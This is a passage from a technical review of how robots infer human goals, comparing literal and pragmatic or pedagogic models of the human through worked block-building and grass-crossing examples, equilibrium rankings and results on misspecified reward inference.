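| best response | 90.0% | 74.3% |
| rational speech acts | 95.1% | 83.4% |
| regularized conventions | 96.0% | 83.6% |

The "rational speech acts" family of models includes Goodman and Frank's example with the hat and glasses. Regularized conventions improve on it only slightly, and the correlations use the best settings found for each model. On the colour task, regularized conventions beat even the literal listener by only 0.3 percentage points. The poor result for best response on that task is more striking. Best response always picks the single most successful option, while people are less consistent.

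Jacob and colleagues criticise step-by-step models because their results depend on where the reasoning starts and their convergence is poorly understood. In the simplest case, however, the reasoning is the same as Sinkhorn scaling, which mathematicians have proved converges. The results do depend on the starting point, but regularized conventions also depend on one, the default semantics. For language, researchers can estimate this default from how people talk. A household robot has no comparable record of what people mean when they put down a tomato, so the usual substitute is what a literal human would do.

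## What a robot misses when it reads a teacher literally

The literal human supplies a default meaning for each action, but a robot can also assume that the person really is literal and reason no further. This shortcut removes much of the computational difficulty, and most working systems take it.

### The human as part of the environment

In Fisac and colleagues' equations, the robot's belief update and the values of the human's actions depend on each other. A literal human removes this circularity. Her choices depend on her goal and the state of the world but not on the robot's beliefs, so the robot can work out how likely each action is before it plans. It can then treat her as a fixed part of the environment that produces observations with known probabilities.

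Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the robot's best response to any fixed human policy is an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP can still be hard to solve, but updating the robot's beliefs takes very little computation. The designer solves one planning problem per goal in advance, with the human alone in the world, and converts the values into Boltzmann probabilities. Each time the human acts, the robot only has to multiply its beliefs by the stored probabilities and rescale them.

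*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example. Its robot arm helps people with motor impairments, who steer it with a joystick while it tries to infer which object they want. The robot assumes that the user chooses movements with Boltzmann noise, favouring those that bring the arm closer to the object without much effort. Liu and colleagues describe this model as widely used in the field. They also make the arm move in a way that shows which object it has inferred, so that the user can let go of the joystick or correct the arm. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, this improved users' understanding and reduced their effort. But the robot still assumes that the user responds to the arm's position and never to what the arm seems to have understood.

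Training from human feedback also leaves out what a person expects the system to learn from her choice. In the Boltzmann formula given in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the probability that she prefers one of two outputs depends on the difference in reward, and the formula has no term for that expectation.

### Two blocks left to place

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a small building game to show how the shortcut can lead to worse results. Lazarski had made the same argument a few months earlier in *One Step to Alignment* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis.

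A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, like pieces in Tetris. The human knows which shape she wants and doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces. She places the first block, and the robot puts a second on top of it, which is right for either shape. Each player has one block left:

- Goal A is the lower, wider shape. Both remaining blocks go at the side.
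- Goal B is the taller shape. One block goes at the side and the other on top.

The human moves first. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block earns −1, so the shared reward is:

| Human places | Robot places | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

If the human puts her block on top, the robot should put its own at the side, because that scores two points more under either goal. The robot's belief matters only if she chooses the side. In that case, the robot should copy her if A is more likely than B, and otherwise build upward.

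### The inference ceiling

Let b be the robot's belief in A before she moves. A literal human who wants A always chooses the side, at least if she makes no mistakes. If she wants B, both placements are equally good for her, so she chooses the side half the time. After a side placement, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of b × 1 and B a weight of (1 − b) × ½, so the literal robot's belief in A becomes

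b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is less than 1 for every b below 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an *inference ceiling*, because making the human more rational can't raise the belief any further. Suppose the robot starts at b = 0.2 and expects Boltzmann mistakes from a human who values only her own block. A side placement raises its belief in A to 0.306 at β = 1, 0.329 at β = 2, and 0.333 with a perfectly rational human.

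The robot copies her only if its belief in A, 2b/(1 + b), is above ½, which requires b to be above 1/3. Below that, a human who wants A gets B instead. Her only sensible moves are to place her block at the side or on top, and in either case the robot puts the last block in the other position.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the literal robot as *incorrigible* in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct it in time. The robot's arithmetic is correct. If people chose at random between equally good placements, B would be the better guess after a side placement. But the robot misses that a person who wanted B, and knew the robot was watching, would have had a good reason to choose the top. A display like Liu and colleagues' might show the person sooner that the robot had inferred the wrong shape, but it wouldn't give her a placement that changed the outcome.

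The same limit applied to the walker in the grass example. Her probabilities are identical, with "off limits" in place of A and the pavement in place of the side, so the robot's belief in "off limits" rose only from 1/2 to 2/3. That was enough to keep the robot off the grass, but if its initial belief had been below 1/3, it would have taken the shortcut whatever she did.

The general lemma covers any number of goals. Let n(θ) be the number of actions that are equally best for a literal human with goal θ. As she becomes perfectly rational, the literal robot's belief in θ after action a approaches

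[b(θ) / n(θ)] / Σ [b(θ′) / n(θ′)]

where the sum runs over all the goals for which a is a best action. If a isn't a best action for θ, the belief in θ goes to zero. If a is best for θ and also for some other goal that the robot considers possible, the belief in θ stays below 1.

Suppose three goals are equally likely, the first has one best action, the second has two and the third has three, and the teacher takes an action that is best for all of them. The goals get weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, so the robot's belief in the first goal can't exceed 6/11, or about 55%.

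When two goals have exactly the same best actions, the robot learns nothing about which one the teacher wants. Liu and colleagues' example of a tissue and a cup on a cluttered table comes close to this. If both lie in the same direction, the most efficient joystick push is the same for both.

The ceiling applies to a single action. In the block game, a side placement doubles the odds of A, and each repetition of the same choice would double them again. A robot that initially gave A a 1% probability would need seven side placements to rate A more likely than B. So a literal robot can often recover in a long task with many informative moves. But the block game has only one move left, and in real tasks an early mistake may be hard to undo.

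The ceiling also depends on counting all side placements as one action. If the robot treated the four sides of the stack as separate actions, there would be four best actions for A and five for B. The ceiling would fall to 5b/(4 + b), and the human could not get A whenever b was below 4/9.

Some evidence suggests that grouping is closer to how people choose. In an online experiment, *LESS is More* gave people a choice between one route to the left of an obstacle and three similar, equally short routes to the right. The Boltzmann model, with preferences fitted to an earlier choice between one route on each side, predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. A model that discounts similar options predicted 47.5%, which was statistically compatible with the choices of the 37 people in that condition. With so few people, the result is better evidence against counting every route separately than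 for any particular way of grouping them.

### How a noisy robot breaks the tie

Letting the human respond to the literal robot, and then letting a new robot respond to her, doesn't fix the problem when both players are perfectly rational and b is below 1/3. The literal robot ensures the pair builds B whatever she does, so each of her placements earns 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B. She therefore has no reason to prefer one placement over another, and the literal pair is already in equilibrium. At b = 0.2, this pair averages 1.6 points, while the best pair would always earn 2.

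Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this problem by having the human imagine a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. With b = 0.2, their four steps are as follows.

**Literal human (H0).** She chooses the side if she wants A, and either placement with equal probability if she wants B.

After a side placement, the literal robot (R0) assigns A a probability of 1/3. Copying the teacher is then worth 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 on average, and building upward is worth 1.33, so a Boltzmann robot with β = 1 copies her 34% of the time. After a top placement, building at the side is better by 2 points, and the robot wrongly builds upward only 12% of the time.

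**Pedagogic human (H1).** She works out what each placement would earn with this robot:

| Her goal | Value of side | Value of top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If the teacher wants A, the side is now clearly better, because the robot will sometimes copy her by mistake, which helps. If she wants B, the same mistake would spoil the shape, so the top is safer because the robot is less likely to make a mistake after it. When she considered only her own block, the two placements were equally good for B.

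The **pragmatic robot (R1)** assumes that she is this pedagogic human and always picks the better placement. Only a human who wants A would then choose the side, so after a side placement the robot's belief in A goes to 1 and it copies her. After a top placement, its belief in B goes to 1 and it builds at the side. Both shapes now earn the full 2 points.

Only the robot that the human imagines makes these mistakes. The pragmatic robot always takes the best action, but its code comes from a small difference in how often a worse robot would make mistakes. The same argument works for every b strictly between 0 and 1, because the literal robot always has some belief in A after a side placement. That belief makes copying H1 at least slightly less bad than building upward after a top placement, so she always has a reason to choose the top when she wants B.

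Listeners who take "some" to mean "not all" reason in much the same way, since the speaker could have said "all". *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) reports that the strength of this inference varies a lot from sentence to sentence, and points out that a listener can't be sure which other words the speaker had in mind. The inference is easier for the robot in the block game because it knows that the only alternative was the top.

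### Games in which every goal has its own signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac then ask when one round of this reasoning is enough. To answer this, they compare the pair with an *oracle* pair, in which the robot also knows the goal and the two can plan as a single agent. The oracle value V(s; θ) is the most such a pair can earn from state s. Since extra knowledge can't hurt players who share a reward, no real pair can do better.

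A game is *action-separable* at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions:

- **Distinct signals.** Every action that is best for the pedagogic human under one goal is worse than some other action under every other goal. No two goals then share a best action.
- **No cost.** After any of these signals, the pair can still earn the full oracle value for that goal.

By the theorem, H1 and R1 form an optimal equilibrium in such a game once their mistakes have vanished. For any goal, the human chooses a signal that belongs only to that goal, so the robot becomes certain of it. The two can then follow the oracle plan, and they earn the full oracle value because the signal did not reduce their reward. No other pair can therefore earn more on average, and an optimal pair is always an equilibrium when the reward is shared.

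The result covers the rest of the game as well as the next move. It relies on QMDP, an approximation for POMDPs in which the planner assumes it will know the hidden state after its next action. This assumption is usually too optimistic and leads planners to undervalue gathering information. In an action-separable game it holds, because one human action removes all the uncertainty.

Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, the algorithm that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac built on the theorem, runs through the same steps:

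1. Find the literal human's best actions for each goal.
2. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief and its noisy replies.
3. Compute what each human action is worth under each goal, given those replies, and list the best actions for each goal.
4. If any action appears on two lists, or falls short of the oracle value, report that the game isn't action-separable. Otherwise, return the lists as the code.

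The robot then finds the goal whose list contains the human's action and follows the oracle plan for that goal. The running time is O(|Θ||A_H||A_R|), the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. With ten of each, that is on the order of 1,000 calculations, compared with 10²⁰ pairs of policies.

This doesn't include the time to compute the oracle values, which the algorithm takes as given. Computing them requires a full plan for every goal, covering every state that might follow. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say the method is as efficient as solving the game with a known goal, which is a large improvement over planning with beliefs. But some tasks are hard even when the goal is known, and a robot in a kitchen with many objects may not be able to compute exact values.

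Any code the algorithm returns in step 4 is optimal, whatever level of noise the designer chose for the imagined robot, because the proof of the theorem needs only distinct signals with zero cost, however the algorithm found them. If the algorithm reports failure, a perfect code may still exist.

### How reliable the human has to be

The theorem describes a limit in which the human always picks the better action, however small its advantage. Real people don't always do this, and in the block game the advantage can be tiny.

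Let β_H be the human's reliability and β_R that of the literal robot she imagines. If b is below 1/3, a more reliable imagined robot copies her less often after a side placement, so the two placements become harder to tell apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that for large β_R, the human's advantage from choosing the right signal is about

2 exp(−κβ_R), where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b)

β_H then has to grow exponentially with β_R to make up for this. If β_R is very small, the imagined robot replies almost at random whatever she does, and β_H has to grow in proportion to 1/β_R instead. At b = 0.2, these are the values of β_H at which a side placement is just enough to convince the pragmatic robot that A is more likely than B:

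| β_R | β_H needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 545 |

A designer can mostly avoid the exponential growth. The imagined robot is never built, so the designer can set β_R to 1, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do in most of their calculations. If b is 1/3 or more, the problem doesn't arise, because the literal robot is already willing to copy the teacher.

A very low prior is harder to deal with. At b = 0.01 and β_R = 1, a human who wants B gains only 0.017 points by choosing the top. People who want B must still choose it about 99% of the time, or their careless side placements will outnumber the deliberate ones of people who want A. That takes a β_H of about 270, or about 250 with the best choice of β_R, and no one is that sensitive to a difference of less than a fiftieth of a block.

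The human can be much less reliable once both players know the code. If she expects the robot to copy a side placement, choosing the side when she wants B loses her 2 points instead of 0.017. By the same arithmetic, a β_H of 2.3 is then enough to keep the robot's interpretation correct at b = 0.01. The need for extreme reliability therefore comes from deriving the code by imagining a literal robot. A user who learned the code another way, perhaps from a few practice rounds, wouldn't have to be so reliable. She would still have to learn it, because always building B is also self-consistent at that prior.

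Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by computing beliefs in the two-goal block game for a range of priors and values of β. The curves match the theory. As the human becomes more reliable, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling and the pragmatic robot's approaches 1. This checks the algebra on one small example. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would choose the top to signal B.

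The analysis also leaves out some things people might do. For instance, the human could put a block far away from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude this as extremely unlikely under either goal, and suggest that a robot that saw it would usually lose confidence and do nothing. Someone who wants B but isn't teaching will also put her block at the side half the time, and a robot that has become certain of A will then build the wrong shape.

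### Games without separate signals

The game with the blue and red buttons isn't action-separable, even though a perfect code for it is easy to find. A button does nothing unless the robot responds, so a literal human is indifferent between the two buttons whichever object she wants. The literal robot learns nothing from her choice and responds to both buttons the same way. The pedagogic human then has no reason to prefer either button, so both appear on both lists and the algorithm reports failure.

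Even a very slight tendency to press the matching colour would change this. Suppose both objects are equally likely, and the literal robot believes that people press the matching colour 51% of the time. After a blue press, a noisy robot with β = 1 picks the blue object 50.5% of the time, so a perfectly rational human who wants the blue object will always press blue. The pragmatic robot can then infer which object she wants without error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the literal human to a focal point because her habits determine which code the players arrive at, and if she has no relevant habits, the further reasoning has nothing to amplify.

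A planner that controlled both players wouldn't need such habits. Once it had the oracle values, it could match every goal to a different action that loses no reward, which is a standard problem with fast algorithms. In the button game, it would pick one of the two codes arbitrarily. The block game has only one perfect code, because a human who wants A loses reward unless they use the side, which leaves the top for B. The test of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method therefore used a game where the players can't settle on different perfect codes.

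Games can also fail because signalling loses points. When the grass was wet and three trips were left, the woman gave up 1.5 points, which an oracle pair would have kept, to show that it was open. Teaching was still worthwhile, but the theorem doesn't cover how many rounds of reasoning such games need.

The most restrictive requirement may be that no two goals share a signal, since a game then needs at least as many human actions as goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 20,000 possible actions but over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. This requirement also excludes games in which sharing a signal does no harm. In the tool example, two buttons were enough for six tools because the robot didn't have to know which tool on the tray she wanted.

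The hard part of the games behind Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' 63% limit is deciding which goals should share a signal. Action-separable games don't require that decision. Shared signals would give the robot only part of the answer at each step, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave them to future work.

Even the block game fails the test at its first move. The human's only sensible action is to place a block on the empty table, which is best for both goals. The algorithm would classify the game as not action-separable, although the pair loses nothing by waiting. The robot can put its first block on top whichever shape she wants, then infer the shape from her next placement.

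## Which wrong assumption about the human costs more

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach the robot has to risk one of two mistakes. A literal robot infers too little from someone who is teaching, and a pragmatic robot infers too much from someone who isn't. When the woman takes the pavement, the literal robot leaves a 1/3 chance that the grass is open, and the pragmatic robot leaves a lower one. If she would have crossed open grass to show the robot it was open, 1/3 is too high. If she just happened to take the pavement, 1/3 is correct and the pragmatic robot's figure is too low.

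### A ranking of the four pairs

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human H and a robot R share, averaged over goals. It can be reward, or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan proved that in every game with a shared payoff,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The two middle pairs both have a literal robot. A teacher whom the robot reads too literally still does at least as well as a literal human whom it reads correctly. A literal human with a pragmatic robot comes last. The proof has one step for each inequality:

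- R1 is the best response to H1, so R0 can't do better with her.
- H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, by the definition of a pedagogic human.
- R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 can't do better with her.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust and may be the safer choice.

The first and third steps require the robot to be the best response under the same payoff that U measures, and a robot that plans only approximately may not be. The second step requires only that the human and the literal robot do no worse than the literal pair, however irrational she is. A dedicated teacher can fail this condition. In the paperclip game, a human who cared only about the accuracy of the robot's estimate lowered the expected total from 69 to 68.1, so if the payoff is reward, she and the literal robot rank below the literal pair.

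The proof also requires the two humans to be one step of reasoning apart. Milli and Dragan note in a footnote that the "literal" level can be any level k, provided that the "pedagogic" level is k + 1. With a bigger gap, a human who reasons more steps ahead can do worse. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated two kinds of speaker, each describing one of five pictures of coloured shapes to a listener. The first expects a literal listener, while the second expects a pragmatic listener and uses fewer words. A literal listener found the right picture 85.5% of the time with the first speaker but 80.5% with the second, who is two steps ahead of it.

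In the same test, the pragmatic listener scored 85.6% and 81.2%, doing at least as well as the literal one with each speaker. This isn't evidence against the ranking, because both speakers chose their words with a listener in mind. Neither was a literal human in the sense of H0, and the simulation left out the pair ranked last.

### The four payoffs on the grass

The grass example shows how large the differences can be when accuracy is measured with a logarithmic score. If the robots only had to name the more likely goal, they would tie, because both would answer "off limits" after seeing the woman on the pavement. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a robot gave to the true goal. It is 0 if the robot was certain and right, −0.69 if it gave the true goal a probability of ½, and minus infinity if it had ruled that goal out.

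The teacher here follows Milli and Dragan's softer rule, so she takes the pavement a quarter of the time when the grass is open, and the literal human does so half the time. After a walk on the grass, both robots are certain that it is open and score 0. After a walk on the pavement, they score:

| | If the grass is off limits | If it is open |
|---|---|---|
| literal robot | ln(2/3) = −0.405 | ln(1/3) = −1.099 |
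| pragmatic robot | ln(4/5) = −0.223 | ln(1/5) = −1.609 |

Both humans always take the pavement when the grass is off limits, so the averages are:

| Pair | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and R1 | ½ × (−0.223) + ½ × ¼ × (−1.609) | −0.313 |
| H1 and R0 | ½ × (−0.405) + ½ × ¼ × (−1.099) | −0.340 |
| H0 and R0 | ½ × (−0.405) + ½ × ½ × (−1.099) | −0.477 |
| H0 and R1 | ½ × (−0.223) + ½ × ½ × (−1.609) | −0.514 |

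The order matches the theorem, but only a score that rewards honest probabilities guarantees this. Under the logarithmic score, a robot expects to do best by reporting what it believes, so an honest robot with the right model of the human is also a best response. If the robot were instead scored on the probability it gave to the true goal, with no logarithm, a robot that believed "off limits" with probability 2/3 would expect to do best by claiming to be certain of it. With the literal human, the literal robot would then average 0.667 and the pragmatic robot 0.700, because the pragmatic robot is overconfident about her and this score rewards overconfidence. The last two pairs would therefore swap places. Wang and colleagues use a similar score to measure communication in their simulations, so the ranking may not hold there.

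Under the logarithmic score, the loss with a literal human has no limit as the robot assumes deeper reasoning. The robot's belief that the grass is open, after a walk on the pavement, runs 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. When this belief is 1/n, the average score with a literal human is

½ ln(1 − 1/n) − ¼ ln n

The first term goes to zero and the second keeps falling. The score is −0.79 at 1/21 and −1.16 at 1/101. A robot that ignored her and stayed at ½ would score −0.69, which is better than the robot does by watching her at 1/15 and below. If the robot expects a teacher who always takes open grass, a single literal walker who walks past it on the pavement makes the score minus infinity.

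This is partly a result of how the game is scored. In the version with the shortcut, all these robots stay on the pavement after seeing her there, so they each earn 1/4 with a literal human. Extreme beliefs are still a risk in a longer task, because Bayes' rule can never raise a belief of 0.

Wang and colleagues did find full scaling more robust than a single step, but in their simulations both partners reasoned to the limit and only their starting tables differed. The advantage grew as the tables grew from 25 rows and columns to 400. They also showed that partners who discover what they disagree about can correct their plans with a simple linear approximation instead of repeating the whole calculation. These results don't help with a partner who isn't reasoning about the robot.

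### Choosing one robot for an unknown human

The ranking compares a literal robot paired with a human who teaches to a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human. A designer never faces that choice, because the designer picks only the robot. In the grass example, the two mismatched pairs differ by 0.174. Of that, 0.137 is the benefit of having a human who teaches, and only 0.037 comes from the choice of robot.

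The useful comparison holds the human fixed. Let G be what the pragmatic robot gains over the literal one with a teacher, and L what it loses with a literal human:

G = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)

L = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)

If a share p of people teach, the pragmatic robot is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + G)

The theorem shows that neither G nor L is negative, but not which is larger. On the grass, G is 0.027 and L is 0.037, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than about 57% of people teach. Scoring by the squared error of the robot's belief, which also rewards honesty, lowers this break-even share only slightly, to about 55%.

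In the block game it can be almost anything. Let b again be the prior probability of goal A, the wide shape, and suppose it is below 1/3, so that the literal robot always builds B. The pragmatic robot goes wrong only when a literal human who wants B happens to choose the side, which she does half the time. The average rewards are:

| Human | Goal | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
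| teacher | A | 0 | 2 |
| teacher | B | 2 | 2 |
| literal | A | 0 | 2 |
| literal | B | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over goals, the literal robot earns 2(1 − b) with either human. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with a teacher and 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b with a literal human. So G = 2b and L = 1 − 3b, and the break-even share is

(1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

| Prior probability of A | Share of teachers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
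| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 14% |

If b is 1/3 or more, both robots act the same way and the choice makes no difference.

At b = 0.3, the four payoffs are 2, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3, in the order of the theorem, so its ranking holds. But if half of the people teach, the literal robot is still the wrong choice, because it averages 1.4 and the pragmatic robot averages 1.65.

The theorem does support a more cautious rule. A designer who judges each robot only by the kind of human it does worse with should always pick the literal robot, since U(H0, R0) is at least U(H0, R1). At b = 0.3, the literal robot scores 0.6 points lower with each teacher and 0.1 higher with each literal human, so it seems like a bad choice unless teachers are very rare. At b = 0.01, the rule looks sensible, because the pragmatic robot would score 0.97 lower with each literal human and only 0.02 higher with each teacher.

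So the answer depends on how many people teach. In Milli and Dragan's tests on human demonstrations, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who had a reason to teach.

### A robot that allows for both

A robot can allow for both kinds of human by expecting a teacher with probability p and a literal human otherwise, and applying Bayes' rule to the mixture. On the grass, at the break-even share, such a robot would score −0.391, compared with −0.399 for either of the other two robots. In the block game it gains nothing, because it copies a side placement exactly when p is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), and so acts like whichever of the other two is better.

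The mixture should help more when the robot meets the same person repeatedly and can find out which kind she is. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this. A model builds block structures from written instructions by two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number, and the natural inference is that the missing detail matches the last structure built. Pia leaves out a detail only when this inference is correct, but it is wrong for 8 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. Like a literal human, Lisa doesn't reliably mean anything by what she leaves out.

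A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question costs 5. If every answer leads to a correct structure, the incomplete instructions are worth:

| Strategy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always trust the inference | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| trust Pia, ask Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

None of the three 2025 models came close to the third strategy. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and got 73.1% of all structures right. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker and got 85.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 questions on average and Lisa 9.5, and got 89.4%.

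In a separate experiment that instead asked for confidence ratings, all three models were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions. On a four-point scale, the difference was only 0.1 for Claude and 0.6 for GPT-5.1, which had asked her nothing. Bila and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and action. People in an earlier version of the task did better in this respect. Half of them typed at least one question, and those who did asked on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the pragmatic one, even though nobody answered.

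Newer models may well do better, but the result is a reason for caution about letting the robot work out whom it is dealing with instead of choosing between the two robots. The robot also has to act on what it notices, and the feedback here was unusually clear because the builder saw the intended structure after every attempt.

### Whether a pragmatic robot leaves people more control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that accuracy isn't the only thing to consider. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong, and that this gives her more control over the outcome.

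The block game partly supports them. When b is below 1/3, only the pragmatic robot lets the human get either shape. Averaging over goals obscures this difference. The literal robot's worst result for any single goal is 0 points, which happens when the human wants A, while the pragmatic robot's worst is 1. Even a literal human who wants A benefits from the pragmatic robot, because she puts her block at the side anyway.

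The pragmatic robot harms literal humans who want B, the shape it expected all along, because it gives half of them the wrong one. If b is 0.01 and nobody teaches, the robot helps one person in a hundred and harms about fifty. Those fifty had control in the sense that a block on top would have got them what they wanted, but nobody had told them this.

A literal robot, like a pragmatic one, takes the stakes into account. This weakens the argument that the pragmatic robot is better because the unexpected goal may be the important one, such as stopping a machine. If the rewards under goal A counted w times as much and all humans were literal, copying a side placement would be the better policy once w exceeded (1 − b)/(2b), or about 50 at b = 0.01. The literal robot would start copying at the same value of w.

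The reply works better when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the designer sets b to 0.1, but 40% of people actually want A. The literal robot still always builds B and earns 1.2 on average. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with teachers and 1.4 with literal humans, so it is better for both groups. In this game its responses don't depend on the prior, whereas the literal robot's prior can outweigh anything the human does. With an accurate prior of 0.1 and only literal humans, the literal robot would earn 1.8 and the pragmatic one 1.1. So "whatever the accuracy of the model" is too strong. The pragmatic robot protects people from a wrong model of what they want, but it depends more on the model of how they act.

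Milli and Dragan suggest making people better teachers instead. They say simple robots might be best if people find them easier to teach. That is plausible on the grass, where a teacher does nearly as well with the literal robot as with the pragmatic one. It can't work in the block game when b is below 1/3, because nothing the teacher does could teach the literal robot in time.

People may also change as they use a robot. Someone who gets the wrong shape twice will probably start putting her block on top, so p could rise with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that much earlier work on modelling people for reward inference assumes that their policy stays fixed. It drops this assumption, and also doesn't require the person to be close to optimal.

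### How errors in the human model affect inference in general

Treating a teacher as literal, or a literal human as a teacher, is one case of misspecification. Most of the theory on misspecification in general is about inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot only watches. Its central question is whether a small error in the model of the human leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

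Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. They measure the error in the model by the relative entropy from the person's real policy to the assumed one. The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the model that makes the inferred reward parameters badly wrong. The proof changes the policy only at the exact actions in the data, which are single points on a continuous scale, so the change hardly affects the overall distance. Hong and colleagues think a model's errors are unlikely to coincide with the data this way in practice.

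The optimistic theorem requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further mustn't make the action attractive again. With a constant c that measures how strongly this holds, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × (average relative entropy between the real and assumed policies)

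Under this condition, better models of people reliably tighten the limit on the error. Tests with simulated short-sighted or overconfident demonstrators fitted this pattern, and so did a lunar landing game with a policy learned from ten people. However, Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

The paper's measure of model error, applied to the grass, shows why the two mistakes differ. When the grass is open, treating the teacher as literal gives an error of 0.131, and treating the literal human as a teacher gives 0.144. If the teacher *always* takes open grass, the errors rise to 0.69 and infinity. The first stays finite because the literal model allows for everything this teacher does, but the pragmatic model rules out not taking open grass, which a literal human does half the time.

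But literal models don't always have this advantage. When the grass was wet and crossing it lost the human 1.5 points, a teacher with three trips left crossed it, but a perfectly rational literal human never did. In that case, the literal model rules out what the teacher really does.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions by their parameters, because two functions can have nearly identical parameters and still rank every policy in opposite orders. They also call log-concavity an opaque condition. Their own distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, if a model's behaviour changes continuously with reward, as in the Boltzmann model, it cannot guarantee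 a small error in the inferred reward, however close the assumed policy is to the real one.

This can happen when someone barely cares about a choice. A Boltzmann human who very slightly prefers tea to coffee picks tea 50.1% of the time, and one who very slightly prefers coffee picks tea 49.9% of the time. A small error in the model is enough to mistake one for the other, and Skalse and Abate's distance counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong the preferences are. In an assistance game, the mistake would barely reduce the human's reward.

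Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss. If the robot's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error can be 0.5, which they describe as very large. Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 900 on entry, so the two cancel and don't affect the person's behavior. At 0.91, the loss is worth 910, which leaves a difference of 10 points. If the robot considers reward functions with arbitrarily large terms of this kind, the difference can outweigh everything the person cares about. A similar result holds for a wrong model of how actions change the world.

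These results depend on how many reward functions the robot considers, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted set might avoid them. A robot choosing between two block shapes has such a set, but one assembling a reward function from scratch doesn't.

Some errors are harmless. If the robot knows a Boltzmann human's whole policy, a wrong value of β does not change the ranking of policies it infers, because the error has the same effect as multiplying every reward by a constant. When the robot has seen only a single walk past the grass, β still affects its belief. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, while a model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the sensitivity to discounting and to the model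 of the world extends to a wide class of behavioural models.

Two earlier papers come closer to the designer's problem. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating an irrational person as Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. The robot then concludes the large one can't be worth much more to her.

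*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, a shopper who couldn't properly judge the cheaper of two packages buys the flashy one, and the robot wrongly concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes her choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of what she wants. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so the paper suggests deliberately erring toward the less harmful ones.

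The pragmatic robot is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because it infers much from what the human could have done but didn't. If the human in the block game never realized she could build upward, her side placement is no evidence against B.

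## What human demonstrations show about the two models

Whether the pragmatic robot's inferences are sound depends on how people act when someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments comparing people who were only doing a task with people who were also showing it to a learner. Milli and Dragan later used the second experiment to test both robots.

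### Doing a task and showing it

In the first experiment, sixty online workers moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner would do after watching their moves.

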